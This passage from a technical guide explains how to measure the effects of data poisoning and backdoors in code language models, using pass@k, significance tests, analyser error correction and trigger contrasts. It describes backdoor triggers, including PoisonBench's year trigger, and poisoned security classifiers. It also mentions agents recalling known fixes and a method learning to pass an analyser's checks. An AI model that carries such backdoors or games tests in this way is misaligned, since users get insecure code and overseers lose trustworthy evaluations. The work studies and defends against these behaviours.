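For code, the usual measure is pass@k, based on functional tests. The standard estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which also introduced the HumanEval benchmark. The evaluator generates n programs for a problem, counts the c programs that pass, and calculates

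pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures.

If 3 out of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. If fewer than k programs fail, every choice includes one that passes, so pass@k is 1. The benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all problems.

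The formula 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives 0.83 instead. On average, it gives too low a figure because it allows the same failed program to be drawn more than once.

A high k in pass@k can hide lost performance. If a model solves a problem in nine out of ten attempts before poisoning and six out of ten after, its pass@1 on that problem falls from 0.9 to 0.6, but its pass@5 stays at 1. A programmer who accepts the first suggestion would notice the difference, so pass@1 is usually the better measure of lost performance.

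### How far chance can move a score

A benchmark is a sample of the problems that someone could have set, and another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error, which indicates the typical size of this variation. For a model that solves a share p of n problems, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80% on HumanEval's 164 problems has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points. If an evaluator compares two such scores as though they came from separate sets of problems, the standard error of the difference is √(3.1² + 3.1²), or 4.4 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 8.7 points. Four of the five HumanEval drops in *Poison with Style* are smaller than this margin.

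The same calculation gives a margin of about 10 points for the FunPoison results, which Xiao and colleagues also measured on 164 problems. At a poison rate of 10%, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B scored 18 points below its clean-tuned control, well outside the margin. The two CodeLlama models each scored 8 points below their controls, which is inside the margin. All three poisoned models scored lower than their controls, but judging from the scores alone, the drop in either CodeLlama model could be due to chance.

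Some of the variation comes from the model rather than the choice of problems, because a model that samples its answers can pass a problem once and fail it the next time. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on three sets of maths problems. The standard deviation of pass@1 ranged from 5 to 15 points and was largest on the small sets, where one question is worth 2.5 to 3.3 points.

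Averaging several answers to each problem reduces this second kind of noise. Miller advises against lowering the temperature instead, because that changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between problems. Extra answers don't replace extra problems. An evaluator who generated five programs for each of 164 problems and treated all 820 as independent results would get a margin of error that was too narrow.

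### Comparing models problem by problem

Two models are normally run on the same benchmark, and the problems that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. A paired comparison takes this into account by comparing the two models' results on each problem. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a statistical test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947, which uses only the problems that one model solves and the other doesn't.

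Suppose a poisoned model fails 12 HumanEval problems that its control solved, and solves 4 that the control failed. The net loss is 8 problems out of 164, or 4.9 percentage points. If the two models were equally good, each of the 16 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either model. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, would then be about 0.08.

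This is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so a researcher could truthfully report "no significant drop", even though the best estimate is a loss of nearly five points.

Kübler and colleagues count only splits in the direction of a loss, which halves the probability to 0.04 and makes the same result significant. This one-sided test is valid if the researcher decided in advance to look only for losses. Choosing it after seeing which model scored lower doubles the rate of false alarms.

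The method can detect much smaller losses when it uses more problems. Kübler and colleagues compressed part of the computation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found an average drop of 0.79 points over several benchmarks. The probability of a split this uneven occurring by chance was about 0.00002.

Not every disagreement reflects a real difference between models. Even at temperature 0, rounding errors can change a model's answer when it runs on different hardware or processes a different batch of requests. Kübler and colleagues cite work in which such differences moved the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, by up to 9%. Pairing therefore works best together with averaging. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates the smallest significant difference on HumanEval between typical models that score about 50%:

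| Comparison | One answer per problem | Many answers per problem, averaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2–4 points |

Most published papers give only total scores, so readers can't do the paired calculation themselves. They would need the researchers to release the result for each problem.

### Showing that a loss is small

A small enough test would show no significant change in almost any model, so failing to detect a loss is not evidence that there was none.

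To support a claim that performance is unchanged, a researcher has to show that any difference is small enough to ignore. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends choosing, before the experiment, the largest difference that would still count as "the same", then checking whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit in both directions. This is an equivalence test. If only a loss matters, the researcher can use a non-inferiority test, which checks only that the interval excludes losses larger than the limit.

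In the HumanEval example, the 90% interval for the loss, which corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level, runs from about 0.9 to about 8.8 points. If the largest acceptable loss is 2 points, the experiment does not show that the poisoned model is good enough, because the interval extends far above that limit.

Singh gives a formula for the number of problems such a test needs. With the usual 5% error rate and an 80% chance of success when the two models really are equally good, it comes to

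n ≈ 6.18 · d / m²

Here d is the share of problems on which the models disagree and m is the largest acceptable loss. The models in the example disagree on 16 of 164 problems, so d is about 0.098. If the largest acceptable loss is 2 points, the evaluator needs about 1,510 problems. With 164 problems, the evaluator could reliably rule out only losses of about 6 points or more.

Singh uses this formula to test for equivalence in both directions, but it gives only about a 60% chance of success in that test. Reaching 80% requires about 39% more problems. The formula is correct for the one-sided question of whether poisoning caused a loss.

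The number of problems needed depends on how often the models disagree, and models with equal scores can still disagree. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between language models and their compressed versions. The two scores were identical in 145 of these, but in 128 of those the models had solved different problems. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none had stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

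A margin can also be so wide that passing the test means little. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, allows a difference of 10 points between the two languages. All 12 models that scored high enough for the comparison passed, although a paired test detected differences of up to 4.8 points in four of them. A 10-point margin may be reasonable for comparing two languages, but a coding assistant that lost 10 points to poisoning would be noticeably worse.

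### Why one training run is not enough

The margins so far describe uncertainty about two finished models. Poisoning acts on training, which is itself partly random. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices, determines the order of the training examples and often the starting values of some parameters. Two models trained on the same clean data with different seeds will therefore not get identical scores.

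*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured the variation between training runs by repeating a fine-tuning run and changing only the seed. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, this variation was about twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) also found large differences between seeds. On one language-understanding task, the variance over five seeds was 18.2, which is a standard deviation of about 4.3 points.

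Pretraining may be steadier. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes and finds them largely stable, with some exceptions.

An experiment with one poisoned model and one control can't separate the effect of the poison from the effect of the random seeds. A paired test with a tiny p-value can establish that these two models differ, but two clean models trained with different seeds might differ just as much.

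If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average difference between three poisoned models and three controls has to exceed about 4.5 points to be significant. With five of each, it has to exceed about 2.9 points. More training runs don't make up for a small benchmark, because every model is tested on the same problems.

The attack's success also varies between runs. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of targeted poisoning, repeated its experiment on three models with three different random selections of data. The attack success rate had a standard deviation of up to 7 points, although the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. An unusually small loss of performance in one run could therefore mean only that the model learned less from the poison that time.

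Repetition is affordable when fine-tuning a small model takes an hour, but much less so in pretraining.

### Faults in the benchmarks

Even a precise score is misleading if the benchmark is bad. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding ability, is an example. It has 500 tasks from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, writes a fix, and passes if the project's tests succeed.

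OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a February 2026 audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. The research institute Epoch AI had once estimated 5–10%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks during training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

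These faults affect a comparison between a poisoned model and its control less than they affect either model's score, because both models take the same faulty test. If neither model can pass the 16% of tasks with broken tests, a 6-point loss on the sound tasks appears as a 5-point loss overall. A test that accepts only one way of writing the solution distorts the comparison more, because a model that had only changed its style would seem to have lost ability.

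Contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data, can distort the comparison in either direction. A damaged model may still reproduce memorised solutions, which hides the damage. Fine-tuning may also make a model forget memorised solutions, which lowers its score even though it is no worse at solving new problems.

A benchmark can also be saturated, meaning that nearly every model solves nearly every task. The tasks are then probably so easy that a somewhat weakened model can still do them, so the loss may not show in the score. The score still looks precise, because the sampling error is small when scores are this high. On SWE-bench Verified, the best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit, and it was unclear how much of the remaining gap models could still close.

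Tests can also be too lenient. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed the tests, and would have rejected many of them. Poisoning could therefore make a model's code worse in ways that maintainers would notice but that would not lower its pass@1 score.

Newer benchmarks need the same scrutiny. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* covers SWE-bench Pro. Five software engineers reviewed each task that an automated check had flagged, and they were more likely to call a task broken than the AI agents doing the same job.

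The software around the model also affects its scores. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the tools and token limits it gives to models, and scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly. An evaluator who tested the control before such an upgrade and the poisoned model after it could miss a substantial loss.

### Damage that an average hides

A large, sound benchmark can miss serious damage that is confined to one subject. Alber and colleagues demonstrated this in a 2025 article in *Nature Medicine*. They simulated an attack that inserted medical misinformation into the Pile, a public training dataset that includes medical literature, and trained language models on the altered data.

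According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, researchers generated 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours. In one experiment, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. This took about 2,000 articles and increased harmful content in the model's answers by 4.8%. Futurism doesn't specify whether that means percentage points or a relative increase, and the two could differ greatly.

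ScienceAlert reports that the poisoned models nevertheless did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. The benchmarks therefore missed the poisoning even though they covered medicine. One likely reason is that few of their questions concern vaccines. The format may also matter, because a model that picks the right option in a multiple-choice question can still write something false when a patient asks an open-ended question.

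The researchers proposed checking the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores accepted facts as links, for example between a drug and the disease it treats. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the check caught 91.9% of harmful answers and had an F1 score of 85.7%. The F1 score combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of warnings that were correct, so these figures imply that about one warning in five was a false alarm.

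This check doesn't depend on knowing what the attacker targeted, which is its main advantage over a special set of vaccine questions. But it needs an existing database of accepted facts on the subject, and it can wrongly flag a true statement missing from that database. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes from the study that benchmark performance can't be the main sign that a medical model is safe.

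Breaking a benchmark score down by subject is of limited help. If two models score near 80% on a subject with 20 problems, the unpaired margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 25 points, so only a drastic loss would stand out. Testing 20 subjects at the 5% level will also produce, on average, one significant difference by chance. An evaluator who suspects damage in a particular subject would do better to write several hundred new questions about it.

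## Measuring how often a model writes insecure code

A program is secure only if no attack on it works, and nobody can try every attack, so the vulnerability rate is always an estimate. Researchers can estimate it with a static analyser, with tests that attack the program, or by having a person or language model read the code. These methods can give very different rates for the same programs.

### Static analysers

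A static analyser comes with many rules for recognising vulnerable code, which makes it quick and easy to use. But the quality of these rules varies between programming languages, according to *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), and some analysers are paid services that change continually, which makes results hard to reproduce.

The rate of insecure code is hard to measure mainly because the same mistake can be written in many ways. Suppose a program should redirect users only to example.com. If it just checks whether the address contains that text, it also accepts example.com.attacker.net. The analyser CodeQL has a rule for this mistake. *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows two insecure programs that the rule catches, two slightly different ones that it misses, and a secure one that it wrongly flags.

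An analyser can also lose track of an attacker's data. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that reads a login token with Python's pickle module, which can run code hidden in the data. CodeQL gave no warning because it stopped following the token at a block of error-handling code. Another analyser, Bandit, flagged the program.

Analysers are also less reliable on incomplete code. CyberSecEval, an older benchmark, contains 1,916 code samples that its own analyser had flagged as vulnerable. When Peng and colleagues ran that analyser on the samples as published, it flagged only 562 of them.

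Finally, an analyser doesn't check whether a program does its job. It will usually find nothing wrong with an empty function.

### Tests that attack the program

An exploit test runs the program and tries to break it. In BaxBench, a benchmark that uses such tests, a model has to write the whole server side of a small web application. Its 392 tasks cover 28 applications, each in 14 software frameworks. The benchmark starts each program in an isolated environment, checks that it works, and then attacks it. To test for path traversal, for example, it can plant a random string in a file that users shouldn't be able to reach and then try to retrieve the string.

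A successful attack is strong evidence of a vulnerability, regardless of how the programmer wrote the code. But exploit tests tend to underestimate the vulnerability rate, because code that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to another.

von Arx and colleagues show by how much. They built a system in which a language model writes the exploits, and accepted an exploit only if it succeeded against a vulnerable version of a program and failed against a repaired one. On BaxBench's own tasks, the new exploits marked more than twice as many programs as insecure as the expert-written ones did. The researchers checked all 71 by hand and found only one unsound. Yet out of 2,227 working programs, the new exploits also missed 164 that the old ones had caught, mostly because they didn't look for passwords stored as plain text.

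Some weaknesses are hard to detect with tests. For example, secret keys look normal even when a program creates them with a predictable random-number generator. In *SECCODEPLT*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2024) use fixed rules for such cases and tests for the rest. Other tests are too strict. When tested with attacks that try to exhaust a server's memory or processor time (CWE-400), programs often failed because of limits that the task had never specified, so von Arx and colleagues left this weakness out of their main results.

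Exploit tests also take a lot of work to write. An expert needs about three hours for one BaxBench application. The automated system takes up to two hours and costs less than $4 in model fees, and a person then needs about 15 minutes to check the result.

### Language models and people as reviewers

A reviewer can notice problems that no rule or test covers, but may also see problems that aren't there. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (since retitled *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*), gave the same programs to three static analysers and two language models, then checked a random sample by hand. They found 21 vulnerable programs and 21 secure ones:

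| Judge | Vulnerable programs flagged | Secure programs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeQL | 2 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Bearer | 9 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Bandit | 3 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

Llama flagged every program, so its verdicts couldn't distinguish secure programs from insecure ones. Qwen once warned that a program leaked secrets through its log, although the program had no log. The sample is small, and the size given in the text, 44, doesn't match the counts. Both language models date from 2024, and current ones may well be better reviewers.

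Human review is slow. Dai and colleagues had at least two people examine each vulnerability and a third settle disagreements, which would be a lot of work for the more than 2,000 tasks in their study. Reviewers also disagree. When von Arx and colleagues asked people whether a set of exploits was thorough enough, agreement was low.

### The same code, different results

In their main experiment, Dai and colleagues tested four methods for making a model's code more secure. SVEN steers the model with learned values placed before the prompt, and SafeCoder fine-tunes it on secure and insecure examples. CodeGuard+ influences which tokens the model chooses, and PromSec rewrites the prompt until an analyser finds nothing wrong. The researchers applied these methods to several models, using two sets of Python problems, one with 1,140 and the other with 1,201.

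CodeQL rated nearly 100% of the programs secure, whichever method the researchers used. On the first set of tasks, Bearer and Bandit gave scores about 25 points lower for most models. For Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder, for example, CodeQL rated 98.8% of the programs secure, Bearer 65.4% and Bandit 74.8%. The analysers sometimes disagreed about whether a method made code more or less secure. On the second set, PromSec made the code of two models less secure according to Bearer and more secure according to Bandit.

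A vulnerability rate from one paper is therefore not comparable with a rate from another paper that used a different analyser.

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, ran a similar experiment with SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec. They used CodeSecEval, a set of 180 Python tasks with tests for both function and security. *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024) describes how its developers checked the tests: for each task, a secure program had to pass all of them and an insecure one had to fail at least one security test. These are the percentages of expected programs that each judge accepted, with the share that didn't work in the last column:

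| Method | CodeQL | Bandit | GPT-4o | Tests of function and security | Didn't work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVEN | 66.3 | 61.2 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 46.0 |
| SafeCoder | 64.8 | 54.6 | 10.1 | 3.0 | 37.0 |
| PromSec | 98.5 | 80.7 | 20.6 | 13.3 | 60.0 |

The researchers conclude that static analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. This comparison is a little unfair, because the tests also reject programs that don't work, and analysers don't check whether a program works. The table doesn't show how many of the rejected programs an attacker could exploit.

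GPT-4o accepted about as many programs as the tests did, but not necessarily the same ones. The paper also reports a stricter score, only for programs that passed every analyser and every test. For all three methods, this score is higher than the score for the tests alone, which is impossible, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

### Security gained by breaking the program

Both studies found that methods for making code more secure often stop it from working. Dai and colleagues looked at programs by DeepSeek-Coder that worked but were insecure. After they applied SVEN, 69 of these programs (47%) stopped triggering warnings but also stopped working. In three quarters of the 69, the vulnerable code had disappeared. With PromSec, it had disappeared in 92% of such cases. In one example, CodeGuard+ left only the import statements and an empty function.

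Researchers missed this for some time because they measured security on one set of tasks and performance on another. In SafeCoder's original evaluation, the fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B wrote much more secure code and did as well as before on ordinary benchmarks. Peng and colleagues tested the same model on CWEval, which has 119 tasks in five programming languages and checks whether each program both works and is secure. After fine-tuning, the share of programs that worked fell from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that worked and were secure fell from 13.8% to 7.4%.

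The share of working programs that were secure therefore rose from 45% before the fine-tuning to 48% afterwards. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to avoid security-sensitive code altogether, which a benchmark of ordinary puzzles wouldn't reveal.

### The functional-and-secure rate

Insecure code can be taken into account by counting only the programs that pass both functional and security tests. Researchers call this measure func-sec@k, secure-pass@k or sec_pass@k. It is calculated like pass@k, except that c is the number of programs that pass both kinds of test. For k = 1, it is the share of all programs that do so. Higher values of k are hard to justify for security, because a programmer with ten suggestions can run them to find one that works but can't easily tell which are secure.

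The joint rate doesn't show why a program failed. On CWEval, 80.8% of GPT-4o's programs worked, and 50.2% both worked and were secure. If poisoning lowered the joint rate to 30%, the model might have become less competent, less secure or both. An evaluator should therefore report both rates. The difference between them, 30.6 points for GPT-4o, is the share of programs that work but are vulnerable. These are the most dangerous because a programmer is likely to use them. Dividing 30.6 by 80.8 gives the vulnerability rate among working programs, 38%.

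Dai and colleagues propose a score called SAFE that gives a secure program partial credit for passing some of its functional tests. One that passes half of them scores 0.38. Partial credit is useful for judging how much work a programmer would save, but it makes a loss of function even harder to separate from a loss of security.

### Correcting for an imperfect analyser

If the evaluator knows how often an analyser is wrong, simple arithmetic can correct the vulnerability rate. Sensitivity is the share of vulnerable programs that the analyser flags, and specificity is the share of secure programs that it leaves alone. The observed rate is a mixture of correct warnings and false alarms:

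observed rate = sensitivity · true rate + (1 − specificity) · (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test.

Suppose an analyser has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. It flags 30% of a poisoned model's programs and 16% of those from a clean-tuned control. The corrected rates are

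- poisoned: (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 33%
- clean: (0.16 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 10%

The difference between the two models grows from 14 points to about 23. An imperfect analyser makes this difference look smaller than it is, even when it has little effect on the poisoned model's measured rate.

The correction also magnifies sampling error, because dividing by 0.6 turns a 6-point margin of error into a 10-point one. If the observed rate were only 6%, the corrected rate would be about −7%, which would mean that the true specificity was above 0.9 or that the sample was unusual.

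The correction is nearly useless when the analyser is poor. In Dai and colleagues' sample, CodeQL had a sensitivity of 2/21, or about 0.10, and a specificity of 1. If it flagged 2% of a model's programs, the corrected rate would be 21%. But because the sample had only 21 vulnerable programs, the sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.30, so the true rate could be 7%, or several times higher than 21%. The formula can't be used for Llama, which flagged everything, because it would require dividing by zero.

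The excess is also wrong if the analyser's accuracy differs between the two models. An attacker might choose a flaw that the analyser can't detect, which would make the poisoned model look as secure as the control. An evaluator can guard against this by checking a random sample of each model's programs by hand, including some that the analyser didn't flag.

### Clean models also write vulnerable code

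Models not known to be poisoned write a lot of vulnerable code. The table shows some rates from benchmarks that run the programs. AutoBaxBench is a set of 40 new applications that von Arx and colleagues created with their automated system. SusVibes, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives coding agents tasks based on vulnerabilities that programmers have already fixed, and the security company Endor Labs publishes a leaderboard based on it. The agents in the table are Codex and Cursor, each with the language model it used. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

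| Benchmark | Model | Works (%) | Works and is secure (%) | Vulnerable share of working programs (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BaxBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 60 | 26 |
| AutoBaxBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83 | 36 | 57 |
| SusVibes | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 62.6 | 17.3 | 72 |
| SusVibes | Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9 | 11.2 | 87 |

The first two rows are for a 2025 model, which had the highest scores of those von Arx and colleagues tested. The other two are from March 2026, from Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* and *AI Code Security Benchmark*.

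Newer models do somewhat better. Cursor's secure rate on the leaderboard rose to 22.9% with Claude Opus 4.7, according to Endor Labs' *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records in the Agent Security League*. Uvik's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a secondhand summary of 24 agent-model combinations, reports a best result of 29.0%, for Cursor with Claude Fable 5, and a median of 14.8%.

These results also contain judging errors. SusVibes uses the security tests that came with the original fix. Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 Takes the Top Spot* explains that some of these tests require details nobody could be expected to guess, so the company leaves those tasks out of the score. Endor Labs also removes results where an agent remembered or looked up the known fix. Its *Recall, Not Reasoning* reports that an earlier version of the scoring missed some of this cheating and inflated several scores.

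The same model can have a vulnerability rate of 26% or 57% depending on the tasks and exploits used, so a poisoned model's rate means little unless a clean model is tested in the same way. The wording of the prompt also affects the results. When Peng and colleagues added a sentence asking for secure code, the joint rate rose from 43.2% to 47.1% for Claude 3.5 Haiku but fell from 39.6% to 36.9% for Llama 3.1 70B.

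The effect of the poison is the amount by which the poisoned model's rate of vulnerable code exceeds the clean model's. A high clean rate makes this effect harder to detect. If the clean model's code is vulnerable 57% of the time, poison can add at most 43 points. The margin of error on the difference is also larger. With 200 independent tasks per model, it is about 10 points when both rates are near 50%, compared with about 3 points when they are near 2%. The best tasks for detecting poison are therefore security-sensitive ones that the clean model nearly always gets right, but benchmarks designed to challenge the best models contain few of these.

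### When one analyser labels the data and scores the output

When one analyser does both jobs, as CodeQL did in *Poison with Style*, its mistakes can inflate the result.

Suppose a fifth of the training programs that an analyser labels vulnerable are actually harmless. A model trained on them learns to write both vulnerable programs and harmless ones that the analyser flags. If the analyser flags 95% of the model's output, the true share of vulnerable programs may be only about 76%. Adjusting for the analyser's specificity on ordinary code won't correct this, because the model has been trained to produce the patterns that cause false alarms.

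Missed flaws also affect attempts to make code more secure. If the same analyser selects the training data and scores the model, examples with flaws it can't detect enter the training data as secure code, and the final score doesn't count those flaws. PromSec has a similar problem because it keeps revising a program until an analyser such as Bandit reports no more flaws. When Tessa and colleagues added useless code to the programs PromSec had to repair, its security score from Bandit rose from 88% to as much as 98%. They suggest that the extra code led to more rounds of repair, but also suspect that PromSec was partly learning to pass Bandit's checks.

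A second analyser would help if it doesn't miss the same flaws as the first. An exploit test is better because a program fails it only if an attack succeeds.

### Why each weakness needs its own result

An overall vulnerability rate can hide a successful attack. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's tasks involve database queries, and poisoning raises the rate of SQL injection (CWE-89) in them from 10% to 70%. The overall rate rises by only 3 points, which could easily be chance. A separate result for CWE-89 on those tasks would show a rise of 60 points.

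An analyser's sensitivity also varies between weaknesses. In Dai and colleagues' breakdown of the warnings for Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder, Bearer reported a broken or risky encryption method (CWE-327) 200 times, more than any analyser reported any other weakness. Bandit found more vulnerabilities than Bearer in total but none of the two weak-hashing types (CWE-328 and CWE-916). An evaluator who relied on Bandit could therefore miss a model that had learned to store passwords insecurely. A sensitivity averaged over all weaknesses can also give a badly wrong correction for any one of them.

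Existing benchmarks are too small to break results down by type of weakness. CWEval has about four tasks for each of its 31 weaknesses, and SusVibes has 200 tasks for 77 types of vulnerability. As with benchmarks of general performance, generating more programs for each task doesn't make up for having so few tasks.

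## Telling the two harms apart in one experiment

An experiment can separate general degradation from a targeted security failure by running the same tests on the original model, a control fine-tuned on clean data, and the poisoned model. The difference between the original and the control is the effect of fine-tuning, and the difference between the control and the poisoned model is the effect of the poison. Without the control, a study can only measure the two effects combined.

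### Building the control

The simplest control leaves the poisoned examples out of the training data. But the poisoned model then sees more requests of one kind than the control does, and those requests may change its behaviour whatever the answers are. Souly and colleagues' control for their Llama model scored below the poisoned model and may have had this problem.

A more closely matched control dataset keeps every request in the poisoned dataset, including any trigger, and replaces only the insecure programs with secure ones. The two datasets then differ only in the security of that code. A model trained on this control dataset may write slightly safer code than an ordinary fine-tuned model, which would exaggerate the effect of the poison. An evaluator with enough computing power can train both kinds of control model.

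The learning rate, number of training steps and training method must be identical. Results also vary with the random seed, so each kind of model needs several training runs.

### Three groups of inputs

If the poison targets database queries, the targeted inputs are database tasks that were not in the training data. The near misses resemble these tasks but should not set off the behaviour. They could be tasks that pass a user's text to the operating system instead of a database. If the attack has a trigger, they could also be database tasks with a slightly wrong trigger. The unrelated tasks should include ordinary programming and other security-sensitive work, such as storing passwords. Without the security-sensitive tasks, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the model writes insecure code only for databases or for every kind of task.

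Testing prompts that nearly match the trigger can reveal that a model has learned a broader trigger than the one in its training data. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned preference data, which consists of pairs of better and worse answers. Prompts in the clean data gave the current year as 2022 or 2023, and prompts in the poisoned data gave it as 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. For 2026 and 2027, which had not appeared in training, it was 28 and 32. The model had apparently learned to treat any year after 2023 as the trigger.

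Fu and colleagues call the result a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and differently once people use it. That is a strong claim, since the model only had to learn a boundary between years that the researchers had built into the data.

### The contrast that isolates a backdoor

For a backdoor, the most informative number is the rise in the vulnerability rate when the trigger is present, minus the same rise in the control:

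backdoor effect = [P(trigger) − P(no trigger)] − [C(trigger) − C(no trigger)]

P is the vulnerability rate of the poisoned model, and C is that of the control. Subtracting the control's rise removes any effect the trigger has on a normal model.

The results of *Poison with Style* for path traversal show why this matters. The poisoned model wrote vulnerable code for 87.6% of prompts with the trigger style and 12.8% without it. The original model, which has to stand in for the missing control, did so for 15.7% and 29.3%. The backdoor effect is

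(87.6 − 12.8) − (15.7 − 29.3) = 88.4 points

With the trigger present, the poisoned and original models' rates differ by 71.9 points. The other 16.5 points of the contrast come from the poisoned model writing safer code than the original when the trigger was absent. That improvement isn't a harm, so a researcher should publish all four rates as well as the contrast.

The contrast also has a wider margin of error than a difference between two rates, because it combines four estimates. With 200 independent tasks per estimate and rates near 50%, the 95% margin is about 14 percentage points, compared with 10 for a difference between two rates. Running both models on the same tasks, with and without the trigger, usually narrows the margin.

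A poisoned model can be unsafe even if its backdoor effect is zero. If poisoning raises the vulnerability rate from 20% to 80% both with and without the trigger, the two increases cancel out. The evaluator therefore also has to compare the poisoned model with the control on prompts without the trigger.

### When there is no trigger

If the attack has no trigger, the kind of task takes its place:

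targeted effect = [P(targeted) − C(targeted)] − [P(other) − C(other)]

"Other" means security-sensitive tasks that the attacker did not target. Suppose poisoning raises the vulnerability rate from 20% to 80% on the targeted database tasks and from 20% to 25% on the others. The targeted effect is the difference between the two increases, 60 − 5 = 55 percentage points.

This contrast is less exact than the one for a backdoor, where the same task can be run with and without the trigger. This one compares database tasks with password tasks, and a normal model may already do one kind insecurely more often, so poisoning could not raise the rate as much there. Reporting the two bracketed differences separately is therefore better than relying on the final figure.

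### A thousand programs from each model

Suppose an evaluator has three fine-tuned models write 1,000 programs each for security-sensitive tasks. One is a clean-tuned control, one has suffered only general degradation, and one has only a targeted security failure:

| | Control | Degraded model | Targeted model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programs that work | 800 | 400 | 790 |
| Working programs that are vulnerable | 160 | 80 | 632 |
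| Functional rate | 80% | 40% | 79% |
| Vulnerability rate among working programs | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Functional-and-secure rate | 64% | 32% | 15.8% |

The functional-and-secure rate falls in both poisoned models, so it can't distinguish the two harms. The size of the fall doesn't distinguish them either, because a degraded model would also score 15.8% if only 198 of its programs worked and 158 of those were secure.

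The functional rate and the vulnerability rate among working programs distinguish the two harms. The degraded model's functional rate has halved, but its working programs are as likely to be vulnerable as the control's. The targeted model writes almost as many working programs as the control, but four fifths of its working programs are vulnerable.

A raw count of vulnerable working programs would be misleading. The degraded model has 80 and the control has 160 because the degraded model writes fewer programs that work. A programmer who keeps asking until a program works has a one-in-five chance of getting a vulnerable one from either model.

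The targeted model's functional rate is one percentage point below the control's. If each of the 1,000 programs is for a separate task, the margin of error on that difference is about 3.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. To claim that performance is unchanged, the evaluator would still need an equivalence test.

### When the degraded model solves only the easy tasks

The vulnerability rate among working programs leaves out the tasks a model failed. Two models may fail different tasks, so their rates may cover different sets of tasks.

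Suppose the control's 800 working programs consist of 400 for easy tasks, 20 of them vulnerable, and 400 for hard tasks, 140 of them vulnerable. Its vulnerability rate is 160 out of 800, or 20%. A degraded model writes the same programs for the easy tasks but can no longer do the hard ones. Its rate is 20 out of 400, or 5%, so it appears four times safer only because it fails the hard tasks.

To avoid this mistake, the evaluator can compare the two models only on tasks that both solve. In this example, both models then have a rate of 5%.

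### A poisoned model that looked like an improvement

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, tested all three models on a different security job, sorting alerts about suspicious programs into malicious and benign. The clean dataset had 1,000 artificial alerts, 850 of them benign. For the poison, the researchers added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice to the data, all labelled benign. They then measured accuracy on ordinary alerts and the share of Alice's malicious alerts that each model missed:

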